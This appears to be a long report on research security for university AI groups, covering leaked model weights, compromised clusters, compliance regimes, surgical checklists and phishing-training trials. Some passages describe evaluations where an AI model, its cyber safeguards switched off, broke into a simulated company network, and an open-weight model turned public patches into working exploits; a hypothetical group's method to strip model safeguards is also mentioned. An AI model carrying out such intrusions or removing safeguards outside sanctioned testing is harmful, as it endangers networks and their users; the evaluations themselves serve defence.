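Stronger login checks would have helped. The security company ESET (2021) later described separate malware on research clusters. The malware's operators also appeared to spread it with stolen SSH credentials, and ESET concluded that two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) could have limited it. Bath also benefited from its existing policy of "No sensitive data on HPC" (high-performance computers), and its security manager confirmed within a day that the university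 did not have to report a personal data breach.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA. It offered the full weights to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories under a non-commercial research licence, and approved applicants case by case. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, somebody posted a link to the complete model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People shared it by torrent, where each downloader also passes pieces of the file to others, so there was no single copy to remove. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta still sent takedown requests.

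The file presumably came, directly or through a friend, from someone with approved access. If so, the vetting decided who received the model first but had no effect on what they did with it. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each approved person has a 0.5% chance of passing the file on. With 10 recipients, the chance of a leak is about 5%. With 1,000, it is over 99%, even though 995 of them would be expected to keep the file to themselves.

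In a letter for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (June 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an online interface or inside its own restricted environment. This would have been enough for many studies, because the researcher only needs to send the model text and read what comes back. Other studies need the weights, for example to examine what happens inside the model, and the senators accepted that full access allows research that closed systems do not.

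Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. The resulting damage is harder to assess. One of the senators' few examples of actual use was somebody running conversations on the dating app Tinder. Nellis reports in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Meta said it would continue giving models to approved researchers.

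Many academics share data and code the way Meta shared LLaMA. They check that the person asking is a genuine researcher, send a full copy and trust that person to handle it responsibly. This works well for material that would do little harm no matter who had it.

### The case that few secrets are left

Kranzlmüller doubted that the 2020 attackers were after coronavirus research. He said that outsiders would struggle to use such specialised algorithms and data, and that scientists always publish such results anyway. His argument applies at least as well to AI, where academics often post papers and code as soon as they finish them. Donovan, who has spent years on research security, accepts that there are few examples of harm from unauthorised disclosure of early-stage research.

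Even leading companies' models don't stay ahead for long. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, take to match the scores of the best public closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. On any of these figures, the advantage gained by stealing a typical company model will expire within a year. RAND also points out that securing particular copies of a model that is already public has no value.

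This is a strong argument against treating everything in an AI laboratory as secret, and it holds for most of what such a laboratory produces. But it does not apply to patient records, which will be just as private next year. It is also weaker for unreleased models, because the published gaps compare models that companies have already released, and one still being tested may be further ahead. Nor does it cover disruption, since a group with no secrets can still lose the use of its cluster for a month.

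### The falling cost of attack

Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to find out whether AI models could discover and carry out an attack on their own. It put the design through a security review and planted no way in. The imaginary company carries out sensitive commercial research, and experts spent five months building its network, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

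Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also reports that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Members of the public can't buy that version of the model, and an alert defender might have stopped the attack. Still, university clusters often have no defender overnight either, and few have had five months of expert attention. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

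Safeguards on commercial models also give little protection against someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000. The delay between a fix becoming public and being installed is worse on clusters. Bath updated its supercomputer once a year, because emptying the machine of week-long jobs took a week or more. A fix can be public for months before a machine on that schedule receives it.

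Cheap attacks matter most to people who think their work is too uninteresting to be a target. Suppose a thief would get $5,000 from a group's data or processing power and one attempt in five succeeds, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. An attempt that takes $20,000 of a skilled person's time isn't worth making, but at $50 each, the thief can try every university on a list. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find their own weaknesses first, so cheaper attacks need not mean more successful ones if someone does that work.

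The opposing case and the AI Security Institute's result therefore affect different decisions. A group needs to keep very little confidential, because most academic AI soon becomes public. But since attacks are cheap, it still needs sound logins and prompt updates on every machine, including those that hold nothing secret.

### The fundamental research principle

The United States has had a rule for deciding what research to restrict since 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".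 Donovan points to a less famous line, under which the government should use classification to control federally funded fundamental research at universities when national security requires it.

Other laws, such as export controls, still applied. The US export rules contain a similar definition, and research falls outside it once the researchers accept restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. An AI group that signs an agreement letting a company veto publication may therefore lose the project's exemption without realising it. The group may then need a licence to share certain technical details with a foreign student, even one in the same room.

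NSDD-189 governs American federal funding, but its reasoning is useful anywhere. Donovan calls it incoherent to want information to be public but inaccessible to the Chinese government. Likewise, if publishing a method would be dangerous, a group should debate whether to publish it at all.

Vagueness is another reason Donovan favors narrow protection. When administrators can't tell whether a project is risky, they often take the most cautious course to protect themselves, and researchers who find the result too restrictive can go elsewhere. A short list is easier to defend because the group can explain why each item is on it and most members will never have to deal with the restrictions.

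The principle has weaknesses, some of which Donovan describes. Security agencies often pointed out that basic research projects had obvious security implications, and Donovan agreed. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have no officials who can classify information, and Donovan has heard that reviews of their new findings almost never happen, so research may be open because nobody checked it. AI models can also combine scattered public facts faster than a team of assistants could, so papers that are harmless separately may pose a risk together. Donovan would address this by governing the uses of AI. A group leader who chooses a short list of things to protect should still expect to get an item wrong occasionally.

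### A procedure for choosing

The first step is an inventory of things people could copy, such as data, code and weights, and things they could use, such as accounts, keys and machines. For each item, the group records where every copy is and who can reach it. The people who do the work have to help, since a central office won't know about the copy on an old laptop. The list would be useful to a thief, so it needs some protection too.

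The group then asks who would be worse off in a year if a stranger copied the item tonight. It looks a year ahead to account for publication. If the group will have released the item by then, the answer is often "nobody". For machines, accounts and data on which results depend, the group also asks how long it would take to notice if the stranger altered or deleted something, and how long to recover.

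An item belongs on the short list if it would cause serious harm and nobody plans to publish it. If the group does plan to publish such an item, it should first decide whether publication should go ahead, perhaps through the kind of risk review that the Alan Turing Institute's team proposed. Everything else can stay open, meaning that colleagues and partners may read it freely. They still may not borrow each other's logins, because in 2020 attackers used accounts with nothing valuable in them to reach other machines.

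Ponce and van Zon advise weighing the cost of protection and any loss of usability against the risk and severity of a breach. They add that the balance will be different for a shared research computer than for an online bank.

### A group of 40

A hypothetical AI group at a British university gets most of its money from UKRI and has one grant from an American federal agency. It has 40 members: the group leader, 2 lecturers, 9 postdocs, 18 doctoral students, 3 research engineers and 7 visitors. They share a cluster with 35 people from neighbouring departments. Five members work on a hospital's dataset of scans and linked records from 60,000 patients, with the names removed. Six others are testing an unreleased language model that a company has lent them and plans to release in June.

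The inventory takes an afternoon, plus two days of an engineer's time. The cluster has 75 current users but 131 accounts, so 56 accounts belong to people who have left or to no identifiable person. The hospital data is where it should be, but a copy is also in a shared folder that every user can read, because a postdoc once needed it there for a weekend. All six people testing the company's model have downloaded the weights, although four of them only send it questions.

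The group sorts what it has found as follows.

| Item | Who is worse off in a year if a stranger gets it tonight | Will the group publish it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient scans and records | The patients, permanently, and the hospital | No | Strong protection |
| The company's model | The company, and perhaps the public if the model is dangerous | No, but the company plans to release it in June | Strong protection until release |
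| Administrator accounts and backups | All 75 users | No | Strong protection |
| Ordinary logins | Their owners, and users of any machine they lead to | No | Two-factor login for everyone |
| Code and drafts from 30 projects | Usually nobody | Yes, within months | Open to members and partners |
| A new way to strip safeguards from AI models | People whom others harm with it | Undecided | Restrict until the group decides |
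| Know-how about training models | Nobody, in most cases | Partly, in papers and talks | Open |

The group argues about two items. The first draft of the list leaves out the models the group trained on the scans. A doctoral student points out that a trained model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data, so the group lists these models with the patient records until somebody has tested them. The student who found the way to strip safeguards wants to publish at once, because companies can't fix a weakness they don't know about. A lecturer would rather tell the companies privately and wait. Locking the code away would give the group a few weeks to decide.

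Strong protection takes a different form for each item. The engineers delete the stray copy of the patient data and move the original off the shared cluster into a secure research environment, a computing system with controlled access. They put the company's model on one server, where four of the testers can send it questions but cannot copy it. Only the two testers who study its inner workings can access the weights. The three engineers use separate accounts for administration and keep one set of backups that nobody can alter from the cluster.

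Suppose the extra steps take each affected person ten minutes a day. For the 14 people affected, that is about 510 hours over a working year of 220 days. Applying the steps to all 40 members would take nearly 1,470 hours, close to one person's full working year, and most of the extra time would be spent guarding drafts the group plans to publish anyway.

The other 26 members notice only that they now need a code from their phones to log in and that the engineers have closed the old accounts. The group leader puts a review date beside each restriction. The restriction on the company's model is due for review in June and ends if the release goes ahead.

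## Using rules without producing box-ticking

The group of 40 drew up its list because its leader wanted one. Many other groups would never do so voluntarily, so governments have to decide whether to require it. A rule would apply to these groups too, but they could learn to produce a record and carry on as before.

### Four regimes in late 2026

The United States attaches its rules to research funding. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, set the policy, and Congress added requirements in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. *Securing University Research Against Foreign Threats*, a summary from the Association of American Universities, lists 21 research security provisions in six acts, including nine in the CHIPS and Science Act. White House guidelines of July 2024 set out what universities' security plans must cover, including research security training, according to *UW-Madison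 prepares for federal research security requirements*. UW–Madison expected to have to certify its compliance 18 months later at the earliest. An official told Science|Business that the policy would affect about 150 of the largest universities.

A newer rule also reaches smaller institutions. Since October 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science outside medicine, has required the senior researchers named on a proposal to certify that they completed research security training in the previous 12 months. Their university must certify this too. Nearly everyone who applies will therefore have completed the training on paper, regardless of how much they learned from it.

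The United States may add more conditions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the idea that open fundamental research is a strategic advantage is "under pressure". The Congressional Research Service lists closer scrutiny of whole fields, such as quantum research, as an option for Congress.

Britain relies more on advice, although several laws also bind universities. The Russell Group (2024), which represents 24 research-intensive universities, expected that from 2025 universities in England would have to report overseas income above a certain value. Wonkhe pointed out in September 2026 that the provision for monitoring overseas funding was still not in force.

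The government has also promised a Research Security Strategy. Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025) records a minister saying in November 2025 that the strategy would present a single, coordinated government view for the first time and would come out "when it is complete". The department writing it closed the following summer. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reported the decision to close it in July. Salmon's *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities* (2026) reports that the science minister in the new department has promised to reduce bureaucracy. The strategy does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

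Some British universities have made the government's advice compulsory. The University of St Andrews' *Trusted Research* says that from February 2025 some university processes require staff to use an online tool, and that wilfully failing to engage could count as misconduct and lead to dismissal. It adds that some funders already want confirmation for each project before they release money.

European Union member states unanimously adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. The EU's approach is based on self-governance. According to the European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026), universities bear the main responsibility for judging their partnerships, while public authorities should supply threat information and advice. The Commission advises against policies aimed at particular countries, because they can stigmatise researchers and miss threats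 from elsewhere.

European funders can be stricter than this suggests. They may screen each project they select, exclude risky kinds of project from a call, require applicants to disclose funding and affiliations from outside the EU, or ask for proof that the university has a credible system for managing risk. The Commission admits that practice differs greatly between and within member states. Its report collects interesting examples, so it can't show how many universities have changed anything.

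Australia is considering a heavier sanction. In September 2026 an advisory committee was examining whether to add research security safeguards to the standards universities must meet to stay registered, though this was still only an idea (Times Higher Education, *University registration may hinge on research security safeguards*, 2026). Separately, the government introduced a bill in November to widen the powers of the university regulator, TEQSA, and raise fines (Norton, *TEQSA reform legislation*, 2026). The regulator's head insisted that regulations change only when people think things aren't working (Times Higher Education, *Australian universities ‘brought regulatory reform on themselves’*, 2026). An existing scheme that covers agreements with foreign governments could also be applied to informal links between researchers (Times Higher Education, *Australia to sharpen research security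 rules*, 2026).

### The case for persuading and the case for compelling

In his December 2025 commentary for RUSI, Neil Ashdown argued that research security will become a box-ticking exercise unless academics' culture changes. He doubts that compliance teams can judge new research, so he thinks a university that responds to government pressure with a few mid-level hires may enlarge its bureaucracy without changing its decisions. He wants the government to persuade academics, and university leaders to direct the change themselves.

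Ross McLennan, a senior research manager at Macquarie University in Sydney, writes in Future Campus' *Research Security is not a rulebook* that five years of guidelines and checklists in Australia have tended to produce paper trails without building judgement. He says the checks slow down honest collaborators but do little to stop a sophisticated adversary, who learns to work within the formal rules. Researchers also stop raising concerns, he says, because they can either do nothing or start a process whose outcome they can't predict. He does not want to abolish the rules. McLennan gives no figures, so this is testimony from an experienced insider.

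The opposing argument is that Britain has already tried persuasion. The official *Trusted Research* guidance dates from 2019, and seven years later MI5 still had to warn universities publicly about a single Chinese funder. Wonkhe suggested that the usual behind-the-scenes methods had failed this time. MPs and research managers responded by calling for tougher measures and more resources, according to Times Higher Education's *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the Alan Turing Institute's team found that researchers had little incentive to follow the guidance because it was difficult to deal with so many government departments.

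According to the UK government's *Government to launch new consultation to protect UK universities from security threats*, 84% of research organisations had begun to change their processes in response to the voluntary *Trusted Research* campaign. In evidence to MPs, the Russell Group called the maturity of the British approach "Europe-leading", though its members have an interest in that verdict. Guidance evidently reaches research offices, but it is much less clear whether it reaches the academics who choose the partners.

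According to Cardiff University, the Turing team proposed that every academic institution should have to give new staff and postgraduate research students security training before it could receive grant funding. The National Protective Security Authority would accredit the training. The team also wanted UKRI to offer grants for research security work, so universities would get some help along with the obligation.

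The Turing proposal and the NSF rule would train different people. NSF's certificate covers senior researchers, so the doctoral students and postdocs who handle most of the data may never take the course. The Turing proposal would cover newcomers but not a group leader who has been there for 15 years. A new student who has just learned to check a partner's funding may then join a group whose leader never checks it.

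QS Insights, a higher-education magazine, proposes borrowing the approach used against money laundering. Countries would agree on standards, put them into national law, evaluate one another and impose consequences for weak protection, all without a binding treaty. Banks' experience with this approach has been mixed. They file millions of reports on suspicious transactions, many of them mainly to protect themselves, and some have dropped whole categories of customers rather than assess each one. Universities can react in the same way. Times Higher Education's *PhDs in limbo amid vague national security warnings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 several Australian universities paused applications from Iran while complaining that the government had not made clear whether it had banned such students.

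The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ashdown thinks a strong, resourced commitment to security should be "the price of entry" for universities that want to specialise in sensitive research. They disagree mostly about whether researchers have to believe in a practice before they will do it properly, or can start because they must and come to believe in it later. Other professions have some experience of both approaches.

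### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items are simple, such as confirming who the patient is and whether they have had their antibiotics. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Health authorities in several countries soon wanted every hospital to use it.

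From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. The hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but the adjusted death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

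In the accompanying editorial, Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, wrote that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. One nurse can tick 19 boxes while everyone else is busy, and the hospital's report will look the same as if the team had stopped and talked.

South Carolina's hospital association and a team from Harvard ran a voluntary programme in which hospitals adapted the surgical safety checklist to their own operating rooms, tried it on a small scale, and had people watch and coach the surgical teams. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) reports that in the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the state's other 44 hospitals, the rate went from 3.50% to 3.71%.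 The researchers estimated the difference between the two groups at 22%.

The hospitals in South Carolina selected themselves, so their results don't establish that volunteers improve while those compelled to take part just fill in forms. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, which makes it less likely that the 14 were already improving faster. But hospitals with energetic managers may have both finished the programme and improved their surgery in other ways during the same three years. The 44 also included hospitals that started and gave up. If they gave up because it was going badly, the comparison makes the programme look more effective than it was.

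The Ontario study is also less damning than its reputation suggests. Its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it can't exclude a benefit nearly as large as South Carolina's. Three months is a short time for a surgical team to form a habit. The two studies also differ in period, kinds of operation and coaching, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of compulsion.

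*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015), reports a randomised study of five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. The specialties received the checklist and staff training in random order, so the keenest could not choose to go first. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can therefore work when staff learn how to use it, even if a reporting rule alone does not ensure that they will.

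The South Carolina result suggests a weakness in persuasion. The 14 hospitals did just under 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, and the hospitals that treated everyone else did not improve on average. A voluntary scheme for universities could improve the ones that already care about security and leave the rest as they were. This would be a bigger problem in security than in surgery, because thieves would move to the universities that had not improved (the waterbed effect).

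Scotland came closer to both reaching and helping everyone, because its national patient safety programme spread the checklist across the country from 2008 and supported hospital staff while they tried it out. George Ramsay and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, linked its introduction to a 37% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have operations saw no such improvement. Other parts of surgical care were changing in the same years, so the checklist probably accounts for only part of the fall.

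Checklists are harder to evaluate in research security than in hospitals, because hospitals can count deaths, whereas a university rarely knows about a theft it prevented or even one it suffered. They also guard mainly against forgetting, so they are little help against a partner who lies.

### Laboratory safety

Universities have already had a similar argument about chemical safety, with the same group leaders and the same rewards for publishing. On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing a liquid that ignites in air into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out and her clothes caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

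UCLA had safety rules and partly enforced them. About two months before the fire, its inspectors visited the laboratory and recorded that people there were not wearing lab coats. They had identified the right hazard, but nobody had corrected it by the time of the fire.

California's workplace safety regulator fined the university $31,875. Prosecutors later brought felony charges against the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the group leader. This was widely described as the first such case against an American academic. The board settled in 2012 and agreed to a detailed safety programme. Harran denied the charges and reached an agreement in 2014 that included community service and a payment to a burns centre, and a court later dismissed the case. A small fine on the university would have cost Harran's peers nothing, but the prospect of a professor going to prison was hard to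 ignore. Fear of prosecution can also make people concentrate on having the right paperwork.

The US National Research Council responded to this and other accidents with *Safe Science* (2014), a report on academic chemistry. Its committee concluded that following regulations was necessary but would not by itself create a culture of safety. It wanted researchers to analyse hazards as part of planning an experiment, and university leaders to treat safety as a core value and fund it. The committee drew on expert opinion and on experience in aviation, healthcare and industry, but did not test whether its recommendations would work in laboratories.

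Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey's *Governing the Gap* (2011) describes fieldwork at a large American research university that was building a new safety management system after government inspectors had found violations. The written rules never quite fitted the laboratories. A rule might be written for a room with one responsible occupant, for example, when three groups share the room and none of them owns the waste bottle in the corner.

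Most staff dealt only with their own piece of the system. A few treated the gap between the rule and laboratory practice as their problem. They talked openly about where the laboratories fell short, asked questions beyond their formal job, listened to scientists' and technicians' different accounts, and worked out arrangements that met the purpose of the rule and people could accept. Huising and Silbey call this relational regulation. In the shared room, it might mean getting the three groups to agree that whoever fills the bottle also labels it and calls for collection.

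In a later study, *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising compared two kinds of safety specialist in university laboratories. The radiation specialists did a lot of dull work themselves, such as checking benches for contamination and collecting waste. This brought them into the laboratories regularly, where they learned how the scientists worked. The scientists tended to do what they asked. The biosafety specialists had handed such chores to others and concentrated on expert advice. They met more resistance, despite having comparable expertise.

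Fieldwork at one or two universities can show how a rule comes to work, but not how often this happens or how many accidents it prevents. For research security, such fieldwork raises a practical doubt about teams that only review forms. A security adviser who helps a postdoc set up an account for a visitor will see that the group also has an old shared password, which someone reading the visitor form in another building would miss.

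### What a rule needs to become a habit

A rule is easier to turn into a habit when it applies at a particular moment in the work. Surgeons pause before they cut, and a research group could similarly pause before somebody signs an agreement, opens an account for a visitor or sends a model's weights to a partner. NSF's certificate applies when a group submits a proposal, which may be eight months before anyone decides whom to share the data with. The certificate can still be useful, but something else has to remind people of the training when they make that decision.

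People need some freedom in how they carry out a rule. Suppose a university requires two people to consider who funds a foreign partner before a research group shares any item on its protected list with that partner. A group of six can do this over coffee, while a group of 40 might put it on the agenda of its Tuesday meeting. Both meet the requirement if they can say what they found and what they decided. If the university prescribes a four-page form instead, the group of six will probably leave its newest member to fill it in.

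Groups can adapt a check as long as they keep the step that makes it work. A hospital may add an item to a surgical checklist or change the order, but a team that drops the pause loses the step that makes people talk to each other. In a partnership check, the step to keep is having somebody look for the answer before the group shares anything.

Universities need people who can answer the questions that rules raise. Science Europe's *Research Security* (2025), from an association of European research funders and institutes, warns that screening tools are not enough without trained staff who can interpret the red flags. Ben Moore describes a five-year Canadian scheme worth Ca$125 million, which universities have used to improve laboratory and computer security and, in some cases, to hire analysts who investigate partners from public sources. Without such help, a rule may stop the research altogether.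 According to Times Higher Education, the MPs who called Britain's response slow also complained that it forces cautious universities to give up potentially valuable collaborations.

A rule also needs a consequence that somebody would actually impose on people who ignore it. UCLA's inspection report had too little force behind it, while the Australian idea threatens a penalty too severe to be believable. A regulator is unlikely to deregister a large university because one chemistry group skipped a check, and everyone involved knows this. The threat might still get a vice-chancellor's attention, which Ashdown considers essential, but it would be a poor way to correct a group leader. Some funders use a more believable penalty, holding back a single project's money until the checks are under way. This affects the person who can fix the problem and ends once they have fixed it.

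Exemptions also make a rule easier to take seriously. If every collaboration needs the full check, including a joint paper on medieval grammar, researchers will come to see the check as a formality, and may still see it that way when the partner is a missile laboratory. The group of 40 reduced this risk by keeping its list short. A university could do the same by exempting work that involves no protected item and no partner with known military or intelligence ties. It would miss a few bad cases, including some with hidden ties, but its advisers would have time to examine the remaining cases properly.

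How long people need to get used to a security rule is perhaps the least certain factor, and nobody can infer it from three months in Ontario and three years in South Carolina. But a university that rewrites its forms every year, as government guidance changes, gives people little time to adjust.

### Signs that a rule has become box-ticking

Near-perfect compliance figures, such as those Ontario's hospitals reported, are one warning sign of box-ticking because they can hide incomplete checks. In *Compliance and Use of the World Health Organization Checklist in UK Operating Theatres*, Sharon Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them, but they communicated all the required information in only 55% of those pauses, and somebody from the team was missing in nearly a quarter. They attempted the final check in just 9%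 of operations. If hospitals had recorded only whether teams began the pause, compliance would have looked fairly good.

If most partnership checks are dated after the agreement, researchers are documenting decisions they have already made. Identical wording across different projects suggests that people are copying the last form that was approved. But the wording may also match because a group often works with the same few partners, so somebody should read some of the forms before drawing conclusions.

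It also helps to ask what the process has changed. Suppose a university checks 600 new partnerships in a year and approves 598 without alteration. This may mean that almost all the partners are harmless, or that staff are approving whatever arrives. To find out, an experienced adviser could investigate afresh 30 of the approved cases, chosen at random. If the adviser would have added a condition to 6 of them, the process is missing a needed condition in about one approved case in five. With so small a sample, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one in twelve to more than one in three.

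Another sign is the same finding in one inspection after another, as with the lab coat problem that UCLA left uncorrected. The inspectors can see the problem, but either nobody has the authority to fix it or nobody with the authority wants to.

McLennan's "quiet avoidance" is harder to spot because it leaves no record. A research office that receives fewer awkward questions each year may conclude that people understand the rules, when in fact they have learned not to ask. Researchers may also choose topics and partners that don't trigger a check, or keep a collaboration informal so there is nothing to sign. McLennan suspects that universities in this position protect themselves from blame without asking whether they are "truly becoming more secure, or merely more cautious". An adviser who regularly spends time in the laboratories has some chance of hearing about such avoidance.

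## Training and what it changes

Many American researchers first encounter research security in an online course. In January 2024, NSF and three other federal agencies published four training modules that explain what research security is, what researchers must disclose about outside posts and funding, how to manage risk, and how to collaborate internationally. The modules include scenarios and quiz questions, and together take a few hours. The SECURE Center, an NSF-funded body that helps universities with research security, later condensed them into a single course that takes about an hour and also satisfies NSF's training requirement.

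The CHIPS and Science Act requires institutions with federal research funding to train all "covered personnel", who in practice are mostly the senior people on a proposal. In the group of 40, they would be the group leader and perhaps one lecturer, but not the engineers who run the cluster.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the course changes what researchers do. At the National Academies' 2025 workshop, Sarah Stalker-Lehoux of NSF said that counting completed courses could help gauge awareness, but that it isn't clear whether training is effective or sufficient. The requirement makes this harder to test, because if every applicant takes the course every year, there is no untrained group for comparison. A university could still invite half its departments, chosen at random, to discuss real cases as well as take the course, then compare how soon people in each half tell it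 about new outside posts.

Companies and hospitals have tested security training much more thoroughly, though mostly on one narrow problem.

### Trials of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into typing a password on a fake website or opening a malicious attachment. Many employers use embedded phishing training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who falls for one. The theory is that people learn best just after making a mistake.

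*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a test of phishing training on 14,733 employees of a large company whose businesses include logistics, transport and finance. Each person received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with training did worse, with 2,730 dangerous actions (roughly 4.6% of the emails they received) against 2,155 (roughly 3.7%).

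The researchers suspected that some employees had misunderstood the page and felt safer than they should have. In a later study by the same group, a few employees said they had thought a training page meant the IT department had stopped a real attack.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, found a small benefit from training. In 2023 the health system of the University of California San Diego sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked. On average, the trained groups fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

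The choice of email affected how many people were fooled far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of people fell for a message about their Outlook password, while nearly 31% fell for one about vacation policy. A manager who sends a scam that is hard to recognize in January and an easy one in June will see a large improvement even if staff have learned nothing. By the end of the eight months, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

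In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tried to reproduce the earlier disappointing results with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched lectures and took a quiz, a second did the same and then practised on sample emails, and a third had no training until the study was over. After the first two groups were trained, every employee received one fake email, and 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

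The paper's title slightly overstates what its data show. The company had to train most of its staff to satisfy regulators, which left only 462 people in the untrained group. Chance alone could move that group's click rate by nearly three percentage points either way, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the one Ho and colleagues found. The project also shows how unreliable early announcements can be. Rozema and Davis's poster on it, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), attributed a 37% rise in reporting to interactive training. In the full paper, 9.9% of the interactive-training group reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

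Considering the three trials together, the usual kinds of phishing training seem to do something between slight harm and slight good.

None of these trials took place among academics in general. The closest evidence is from *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 faculty and staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email, and so saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with about 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people, such as how much they know about computers or how much pressure they face at work. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

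Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so these records can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking without consequences. The lesson's content may matter, because the estimated increase shrank to about 0.1 points when the lesson both appealed to people's emotions and told them how to report a suspicious email. That comparison covers only 17 lessons, which weren't randomly assigned, so a randomized trial would be worthwhile.

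### The reminder and the lesson

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested which part of embedded training helps. They worked with a Swiss company that randomly divided 4,554 employees into nine groups and sent them three fake emails over six weeks. One group saw the usual lesson after a mistake. Another saw no lesson but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to compulsory training. People in the control group didn't learn that they had failed a test.

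Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the lesson and 1.5% of those who received the warning. The warning worked about as well as the lesson even though it gave no advice on spotting scams, so the researchers concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists.

These percentages represent very few people: ten in the control group, one who saw the lesson and two who received the warning. The reminder also always came with either a lesson or a threat, so nobody knows what it would do alone. But interviews with 25 of the employees make the explanation more convincing. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it, and some had closed it as soon as they realised the email was a test. One who did read it said it contained "all the rules you know",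 yet had fallen for every fake email in the study. Others described clicking through a full inbox without stopping to think about any one message.

The interviewees were volunteers, but the records from San Diego match their accounts. More than half of the training sessions there ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

The Swiss company required employees who had failed twice to read the lesson, and their managers had to check that they had. These employees did no better afterwards than similar people who did not have to read it, but the analysis included only about 20 of them, so it could have detected only a large effect. Delaying the lesson until the next day made no clear difference either, which casts some doubt on the idea that people are especially teachable just after a mistake.

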